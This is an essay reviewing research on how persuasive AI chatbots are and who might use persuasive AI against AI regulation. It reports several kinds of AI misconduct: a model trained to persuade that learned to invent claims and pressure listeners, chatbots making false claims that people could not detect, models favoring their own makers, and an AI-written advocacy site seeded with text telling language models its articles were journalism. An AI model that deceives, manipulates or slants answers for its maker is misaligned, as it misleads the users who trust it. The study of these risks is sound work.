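People in the conversations could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. How strongly they felt that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

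Errors by the automated checker could explain part of this result. If it sometimes marked true claims as false and false ones as true, the two categories would look more alike than they are. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

In a legislative hearing or a televised debate, an opponent can correct a false claim about an AI law and embarrass the person who made it. No opponent is present in a private chat, so supporters of a law could not count on the facts to win people over. Some people might look a claim up afterwards, but these results suggest that few would suspect they needed to.

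### Voters in three countries

AI has also changed how people feel about candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The chatbot's instructions were to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences.

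The conversations increased support for the promoted candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They worked better on people who had opposed the candidate than on those who already leaned toward the candidate, and better when they focused on policy than on personality. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because a 2-point shift in support does not mean that 2 percent of people changed their vote.

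In Canada, the chatbots promoted Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they promoted Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports similar effects in both countries.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect in Massachusetts, where chatbots arguing about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs shifted opinions by more than 10 points. A plausible reason is that most people had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment but had thought very little about psychedelics. Similarly, in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not statistically clear on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, although each group of topics was small.

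Opinions about AI laws are probably less fixed than opinions about Trump, and more like opinions about psychedelics. Most voters have never had to decide whether a developer should report a safety incident within 72 hours or 15 days. This makes them easier to persuade, which would help a campaign for stricter rules as much as one against them. Voters could become harder to persuade if AI becomes a partisan issue, because they would then have a side to defend.

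Of the 27 rhetorical strategies Lin and colleagues looked for, using facts was again among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less persuasive. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries, even though they had the same instructions to stick to facts.

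People talked only with chatbots in these experiments, so we can't tell from the results whether a good human campaigner would have done as well. But conversation does seem to be more persuasive than a one-way message. Simon reports that in the 2025 study of 707 issues, talking with an AI changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a single message did, depending on the model.

### How far do the results carry over to real politics?

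The participants in all of these experiments were volunteers, and most were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people about £12 an hour to read and answer messages that most voters would be free to ignore. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined, and in people's first session as well as later ones, but everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part.

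Text suits AI particularly well. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and most people can speak several times faster. AI would also have to slow down in a spoken conversation so that a listener could follow. Since slowing the AI was enough to remove its lead in text, its lead might shrink or vanish in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues also think that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to face, but they cite research showing that political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and that skilled listening over video did not increase persuasion.

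The chat software also limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner can keep a file of good answers, or have an AI write them. AI's victory over humans may therefore partly reflect these limits, but that would not much help the supporters of an AI law, who would face the same large volume of arguments whether a person or a program sent them.

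Persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. People often discuss politics with friends and colleagues, and a message from a friend can be unusually effective. A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill may listen mostly to a few trusted aides and allies, and no experiment described here compared AI with persuaders like them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The most relevant comparison for AI laws would be with professional lobbyists.

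Participants might also have said they agreed to please the researchers. This could explain some of the 13-point effect, because the control group discussed something non-political and had no opinion to go along with. It is less likely to explain AI's lead over humans, since people who talked with a human had just as much reason to be polite. Politeness is also a less likely explanation for the donations, which cost people a small amount of real money, and for the part of AI's effect on attitudes that was still detectable five to ten months later.

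Outsiders can check only some of this work. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data behind their statistics and 24 sample conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research and employs several of the researchers, does not let them share the other transcripts. The field is also small. Of the researchers who worked on the 2026 experiments, Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin also worked on the quiz study, and Kobi Hackenburg and Hannah Rose Kirk also worked on the formal debates. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be.

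Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in these experiments but thinks the set-ups were too contrived to show much about the real world. Linch estimates that AI is, overall, more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than a typical professional. This estimate is based mainly on how little visible effect AI persuasion has had so far. Linch also cites a 2025 review of seven studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though those studies used older models.

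Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, inventing ideologies, directing public attention and reshaping what a society takes for granted, none of which a 14-minute chat can measure. An AI could lack all of these abilities and still talk many people out of supporting a particular bill, one conversation at a time. But some of the most effective campaigns against laws may depend on abilities the experiments didn't test, such as forming a coalition or getting a story into the news.

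Experiments can also understate how persuasive AI is, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that a dishonest campaign would ignore. Linch describes two tests involving ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In the first, OpenAI had contractors rate arguments, and those by its GPT-4o model scored higher than about 78 percent of the human ones. In the second, researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI comments on the forum itself and reached the 98th percentile of users. Their accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The two tests measured different things, so lying may explain only part of the gap. Still, someone secretly campaigning against an AI law could also use accounts that pose as nurses, small-business owners or worried parents.

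## Could AI become much more persuasive before it is superintelligent?

In text conversation, AI is already as persuasive as the argument about AI laws requires, and the models that beat expert debaters were not superintelligent. It is less clear how much more persuasive AI can become. An AI that shifts strangers by 13 points on a 100-point scale might tip a close vote on a bill, while one that shifted them by 40 could reverse a comfortable majority.

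### What makes an AI more persuasive

The best evidence comes from the 2025 study of 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, the largest of which took more than 10,000 times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The researchers varied the models' size, post-training, instructions and information about the listener.

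The table shows gains in points of persuasive effect. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of the AI's claims that were rated accurate in a fact-check.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect | Change in accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate, given the same post-training |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | −12.5 |
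| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 drafts | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | −2.2 for open models |
| Imitating the most successful past conversations | 0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 for the most persuasive models |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 | – |

Post-training could affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but they differed more in persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from using 100 times the computing power. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the versions.

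Their own most successful kind of post-training, choosing among drafts, used the reactions of real people:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, and recorded how far each person's opinion moved.
2. They trained a second model, known as a reward model, to predict how much a given reply would change the listener's opinion.
3. In new conversations, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest prediction.

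With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did not become any smarter in other ways, which suggests that AI can become more persuasive without becoming more intelligent in general. A developer could use the same approach to get around a cap on the size of training runs.

Commercial models gained much less from the same method. The researchers suspect that the 12 drafts these models write are fairly similar, so having the reward model pick the best one helps little.

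Most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not rise. An AI that has to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign against an AI law could spread many errors about the law without anyone deciding to lie.

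Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of all these changes would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect would be 26.1 points. An AI that combined them this way would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

The newer models that beat the debaters had an effect of about 13 points, so they did not surpass what the researchers thought possible in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because the debaters picked the ten issues in the later experiments.

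### Do bigger models persuade better?

An earlier experiment suggested that making models larger had almost stopped making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on ten American political issues, in a survey of 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their slight advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that always does both has no room to improve in those respects.

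Those were single messages. In the conversations of the 2025 study, size still helped, though at a steeply rising price. The relationship was roughly

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

where k is how many times more computing power goes into training. Ten times more gives 1.59 points, and 100 times more gives about 3.2. Frontier models, the most advanced at the time, had an average effect of 10.6 points. To double that by size alone, k would have to be 10^(10.6 / 1.59), or nearly 5 million. The top of the confidence interval for the slope, 2.13, brings this down to about 95,000, which is still far out of reach. Nobody should trust a curve so far beyond its data, but it does make size an unlikely source of a sudden leap. Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

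Conversation accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled 12 results from older models, also found that interactive set-ups were more persuasive than single messages.

Newer models do appear to be better persuaders than older ones. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four models with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in August 2025. The video raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These figures count people who moved into the group of supporters, so they are not comparable with the persuasive effects above.)

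The chatbots spent several minutes with each person and the video lasted less than one, which must have helped the chatbots. But in a similar earlier experiment, a chatbot using an older model had the same advantage and did no better than human campaign material. The improvement may therefore be real, although the two experiments used different samples of people.

Chen and colleagues attribute it to gains in general capability, but their own ranking fits this explanation poorly. xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of their experiments, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A model's usefulness for research or programming is evidently a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

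### The case for much larger gains

People who expect AI to become far more persuasive often point to the amount of feedback available. Jones and Bergen describe how developers could reward a model directly whenever it persuades someone. Models trained by trial and error learned to play Go better than their makers, and a model trained this way to persuade might find weaknesses in human judgment that its makers could not explain. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, which makes 56,283 conversations a very small training set by comparison.

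But most of those weekly conversations would make poor training data, because a chat log rarely shows what a user believed beforehand and almost never shows what they believed a month later. A company could search its logs for people who wrote "you've convinced me", but some of them would have written it only to be polite, and users who weren't convinced often wouldn't say so.

Paying people to talk with a persuasive AI would get around this. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80. A million conversations would cost about £2.8 million, plus recruitment fees and pay for the time spent on surveys. That is a small part of the $100 million that Barnes imagined a developer spending on persuasive AI.

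Lasting persuasion is much harder to train for. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A developer who wanted to reward lasting changes of mind would have to wait months for each batch of results, then separate a small effect from all the other reasons people change their opinions.

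Other AI models could stand in for people during persuasion training and respond within seconds. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained against a somewhat larger one became more persuasive to it and to two models not used in the training. It was still less persuasive than frontier models. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports bigger gains against simulated listeners. With a stubborn listener, one small model's average shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86.

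That second model had largely learned to lie. After 100 rounds of training, it invented more than six claims per game, up from about one, and it pressured the listener with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". There is good reason to doubt that these tactics would work on people. Telling Llama to fabricate did not make it more persuasive to the British participants in 2025, and in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations in which the AI confronted people with rebuttals tended to change fewer minds. Practice on simulated listeners is cheap, but a model may mostly learn what persuades them rather than what persuades people.

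#### Long relationships

Most experiments measure one conversation, while many people will talk with the same assistant or companion for years. A rough calculation shows what repetition might do. In the 2025 study, around 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose an AI shifts someone by 13 points once a month, 40 percent of each shift survives every month that follows, and the shifts add up. In the long run, the total just after a conversation would be

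13 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

and it would sink to about 9 points just before the next one. The later follow-up suggests that the fading slows down with time, which would make the total somewhat higher.

This argument rests on the weak assumption that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first. Someone who has already heard the best arguments may have little left to learn, and in the quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, Claude's influence declined over just ten questions. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations. Data like *Talk2AI* (2026), which covers people who discussed a single topic with one model over four weeks, could settle the question, though its topics are climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation.

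#### Many gifted persuaders in one

AI could also become much more persuasive without any new persuasion techniques. Some preachers, salespeople and politicians have extraordinary influence over part of the public but little over everyone else. An AI that could imitate all of them, and tell which one would appeal to a given listener, would be more persuasive than any human has ever been.

Suppose there are ten such persuaders, and each can win over 20 percent of people. If people's openness to one is unrelated to their openness to the others, about 11 percent of the public (0.8¹⁰) can resist all ten, and the AI could persuade the other 89 percent. If the same fifth of the public is open to all ten, the AI could persuade only 20 percent, the same as with one persuader.

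The experiments point toward the second case. Giving the AI a person's age, politics and reasons added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, and no more than one point under any method. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, those details should have helped much more. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

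This doesn't fully refute the argument, because an assistant could learn far more about someone in a year than a questionnaire contains. A short chat with a stranger also doesn't reproduce the months of meetings and the community of followers through which preachers and cult leaders persuade people.

AI could imitate a little of that social pressure by adding a second AI agent to the conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conversations about eating habits in which a second agent listened alongside the person. After some small talk, people changed their attitudes more if the second agent came to agree with the persuader than if it didn't. But people whose second agent agreed did not change significantly more than people who had no second agent, so the study most clearly suggests that an unpersuaded second agent makes persuasion harder.

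#### Voice and video

The technology for spoken persuasion already exists. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that writes entire competitive debates, speaks them in a synthetic voice and shows an animated face. Expert debate coaches preferred the arguments and evidence it assembled, although a coach can prefer a case without being persuaded by it.

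Political messages on video have been only slightly more persuasive than text, so giving AI a voice and a face probably won't make each conversation much more persuasive. It could matter more for reach, because many people who would never type to a chatbot for 14 minutes will take a phone call.

### The case for a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories, including work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in which human psychology sets hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. On this view, people evolved among others who wanted things from them, and anyone who believed every fluent speaker would have fared badly. People therefore compare a claim with what they already think and consider whether its source deserves trust.

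These defenses look patchy in the experiments. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Suspicion of AI does not seem to protect people either, since labeling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. Human ancestors also never met a speaker who could answer any objection within a second, at length and without getting tired.

On the other hand, a person loses nothing by changing their answer in a survey about someone else's policy. People may be most vigilant when a mistake would harm them, in which case these experiments overstate how gullible people are. The rapid fading of the effects is also consistent with a limit on how persuasive AI can be. Most of the AI's effect on people's opinions was gone within months, and its effect on donations to charity was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

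The limit on how far AI can persuade people is lower on subjects where they already hold firm beliefs, as the experiments on presidential candidates and psychedelics showed. The 2025 meta-analysis also found AI less persuasive on politics than on health, although 12 results are too few to say much about any one subject. Disagreement alone is a weaker obstacle than firm belief, as the estimated 26-point effect among initial opponents shows. Most people's views on AI law are probably not yet firm, so persuasion on that subject is probably still some way from its limit.

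#### When more facts stop helping

The most concrete reason to expect a ceiling on AI's persuasiveness is that AI has persuaded people through the quantity of information it gives them, and people can absorb only so much. The AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, reading them takes about 8 minutes of a 14-minute chat, and reading twice as many would take longer than the whole chat.

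There are signs that extra facts were already adding less to persuasion. In 2025, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The AI in 2026 made about 15 more claims per conversation than the researchers' best combination from 2025. At that rate, its effect should have been more than 4 points larger, but it was about 3 points smaller. The two studies differed in too many other ways for this to be proof.

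Chen and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave some copies of newer models the instruction that had worked best in 2025, to use facts and evidence, and told other copies simply to persuade. Overall, the instruction to use facts did not make the models more persuasive. In the November 2025 experiment, it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 a little, within the margin of error, but it nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with it in August.

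To find out why, they had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest relationship. GPT-5 often did this when given only the plain instruction. The researchers warn that the cause could run the other way. An AI might propose a petition because the person has already started to agree.

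If AI is close to the limit of how persuasive it can be with facts, it could still improve by other means, especially at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that how much people felt they had learned strongly predicted how much their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85) but did not predict what they did. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. A group that wanted thousands of constituents to write to their senators about an AI bill would therefore train its model quite differently from the models that beat the debaters, and researchers have explored persuading people to act much less.

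The evidence supports expecting AI to become several points more persuasive in a single conversation, mainly through post-training. It gives little support to the idea that an AI could talk almost anybody into anything in 15 minutes. It supports hardly any prediction about persuasion in relationships that last for years.

### Forecasts with dates

In 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superintelligent. He gave no date, but the prediction has come true if beating experts at written persuasion counts as superhuman.

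In February 2025, ten forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 41 percent chance that OpenAI would report a model with a "high" persuasion score, before any safeguards, by the end of that year (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI…*, 2025). OpenAI then stopped scoring persuasion as a risk in this way, so the absence of such a report would be weak evidence about how persuasive its models were.

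Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022) drew a larger group of 98 forecasters. Diplomacy players negotiate alliances and betray them, so winning depends partly on persuasion. The median forecast was December 4, 2026, with a quarter of the probability falling after September 2028. This is at best an indirect measure of persuasiveness, because a program could win by planning its moves better than anyone else while being only a decent negotiator. A game also gives clear feedback within hours, which politics does not.

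### Influence without better arguments

An AI could gain political influence without getting better at persuasion, by talking to more people. Suppose it talks to 2 percent of voters and shifts their views by an average of 13 points. The average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points. A better model that raised the effect by half, to 19.5 points, would increase the average shift to 0.39 points, while the old model would increase it to 2.6 points if it reached 20 percent of voters.

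Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. They also expect obstacles, because platforms can demand proof that an account belongs to a person, and most people would rather do other things than discuss policy with a machine.

An AI that people already use for something else doesn't have this problem. If an assistant has been right about a tax form, a rash and a broken boiler, its user has some reason to believe what it writes about an AI bill, even if the argument is ordinary. Jones and Bergen think that people who come to treat AI as an assistant, colleague or partner may begin to defer to it. This kind of trust comes from doing useful work well, so it will tend to grow with general ability, but it doesn't require superintelligence because an AI can give good advice on everyday problems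 without it.

An assistant can also influence its user without arguing for anything. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot can affect which options a person sees and how those options are presented. For example, a legislator's aide might ask for a one-page summary of 400 letters about an audit requirement. If the summary opens with the three best objections and mentions the supporters near the bottom, it will affect the aide's view of the bill, but no test of persuasive conversation would measure that effect. A developer could test every new model in short chats with strangers and find the same 13-point effect each year, even as the number of people who relied on what the model told them grew tenfold.

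## Who would use persuasive AI against regulation?

Persuasive AI can threaten an AI law only if it argues against that law, whether or not anyone intended it to. The companies that build and invest in AI have the clearest motive and the most money. Chatbot users, foreign governments and perhaps AI systems themselves could also have reasons to oppose such a law.

### Companies and their political groups

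AI laws cost companies money and can delay their products, but the industry's main political groups ask for lighter rules rather than none. The biggest is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025). Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An offshoot, Build American AI, was set up to advertise for federal regulation in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Through preemption, a light federal law could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois without those states repealing them.

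Several developers have supported stricter rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that favors tighter regulation. The company also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

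OpenAI's position is less clear. It says it has proposed strong child-safety rules, and that Brockman and his wife support Leading the Future as individuals. But a Washington policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, said congressional offices routinely treat Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. A company can also sincerely support regulation while campaigning for the version that costs it least.

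#### What the election money bought

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives most of the figures for the two networks in the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
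| Primary of Alex Bores, architect of New York's RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry also backed many candidates who were expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

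Bores lost his primary even though Public First spent almost twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat also created problems for the winners. It mobilized AI safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points out that she lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House of Representatives with help from Public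 First.

These results are a poor guide to what the same money could do in a calmer year, because it was a very good year for Democrats and two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Opponents of regulation also may not need to win many races. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it.

#### Ordinary lobbying

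Companies also lobby officials directly, and they are spending more on it. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their combined spending was 61 percent higher than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than all three together, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

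According to the companies' filings, the subjects Anthropic discussed included export controls and the AI provisions of a child-safety bill, and OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. The filings don't show which side a company took, so the totals overstate how much money goes toward weakening AI laws.

None of this campaigning required persuasive AI, and political groups were using similar methods long before chatbots existed. In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future described its methods as television, streaming and digital advertising, direct mail and text messages, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Build American AI claimed a large "grassroots" following, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that it had built its mailing list mostly through paid advertisements.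 Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's warnings about Chinese AI.

#### A news site with no reporters

The best-documented use of AI to argue against AI laws is a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which published 94 articles in under four months. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran all of them through an AI detector, which classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written. About 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and these criticized both Democratic and Republican states for regulating it.

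Johnston worked out from the site's public code how it probably produced an article:

1. An operator entered background information and suggested some questions.
2. An AI "interviewer" collected written answers by email. Under the name Michael Chen, it appears to have contacted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee.
3. The operator clicked a button, and AI wrote a draft.
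4. AI reviewed the draft and flagged problems. The operator typically dealt with all of them within 44 seconds and published the article about 10 seconds later.

The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

Johnston connected the site to Leading the Future through a chain of business relationships. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, had shared the site's articles. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. These links were only suggestive, but Leading the Future then said that an outside vendor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This reply supports the connection, but not Johnston's suspicion that the group was deliberately paying for the site. OpenAI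 denies having funded Leading the Future.

The site is good evidence that AI can produce political advocacy with very little human work, but not that the advocacy persuades anyone, since Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. The site published nothing new after the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

A chatbot that talks with voters would be closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users about American elections. The accounts took conservative positions on candidates and issues. No comparable operation against an AI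 law has come to light.

Companies have reasons not to use persuasive AI against regulation. Voters already distrust them, their employees can object, and a secret campaign against a law could increase support for that law if journalists exposed the campaign. Johnston notes that OpenAI forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. These restraints are weaker for contractors, who can run a campaign that their clients later disown.

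### The firms that supply chatbots

A company that runs a popular chatbot could campaign against an AI law by changing how the chatbot answers questions about it, without needing to buy advertisements or create fake accounts. Even if every campaign had access to the same AI, only the company could decide what the chatbot tells its users by default.

A small bias in a widely used assistant could matter more than a strong campaign that reaches few people. In the earlier example, a chatbot that shifted 2 percent of voters by 13 points moved average support by only 0.26 points. If 40 percent of voters instead asked their usual assistant about a law, and a slight tilt in its answers lowered their support by 1 point, average support would fall by 0.4 points. The 40 percent is the weakest assumption, because most people may never ask a chatbot about AI law.

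Researchers have found biases in chatbots that could produce such a tilt, though none of the results below is about regulation. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. Those recommendations could be good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI-related one, raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more.

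Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey-based study in which language models expressed more positive attitudes toward AGI than people did. A chatbot that overestimates AI's value might also overestimate how much would be lost if a law slowed AI down, but salary estimates don't show whether it would.

Other studies have tested whether models favor their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models downplay controversies about their own company compared with controversies about others. The scores below are on the paper's own scale, where 0 means no favoritism:

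| Model | Maker | Own-company favoritism (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.183 (0.161 to 0.205) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.133 (0.109 to 0.157) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.037 (0.014 to 0.062) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.031 (0.007 to 0.053) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.017 (−0.006 to 0.039) |

The bias varies widely between models. Grok's score is about six times GPT-5.5's, and Llama's is too small to distinguish from zero. Models from the same company can also differ. For example, the later DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.048.

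*Value Leakage* (2026) found no such favoritism in two OpenAI models. The researchers showed models a social media post that tagged one of six AI companies, or none, and asked how likely it was that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave about the same probability whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini gave a lower probability when the post tagged Google. However, a model that is neutral when forecasting technology can still be partial when judging a scandal.

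These biases could be unintentional, since training text may praise AI, or a model may pick up a preference for whatever it identifies with. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated their own company and its chief executive with positive words. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preferences shifted accordingly. This suggests that a supplier could change a chatbot's biases with a short instruction that users never see.

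Anybody can ask a public chatbot the same question thousands of times, so a large bias on AI policy would be fairly easy to find. A small bias would be harder to prove, and it would be even harder to prove that it was deliberate. People outside the AI companies can also influence chatbots' answers by publishing a lot of material online for chatbots to read. The Acutus site allowed AI companies' web crawlers to collect its articles and included a file describing the articles to language models as "independent journalism". The articles' potential reach may therefore be greater than four posts on X would suggest.

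### Users attached to a product

People who depend on or feel attached to a chatbot would have their own reason to oppose a law that removed it or changed its personality. Barnes's pessimistic scenario included users who felt sorry for an AI companion that feared being shut down. The closest real event so far involved a company's decision rather than a law.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model in February.

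The first protest shows that attachment to a chatbot can mobilize people quickly, without a company organizing them. It worked partly because subscribers could cancel, but a legislator faces no such threat from people outside the district. The second shows that a devoted group can lose once it is small. Yet 0.1 percent of 100 million users is 100,000 people, and a few thousand angry constituents can get a politician's attention on a bill that few others are following.

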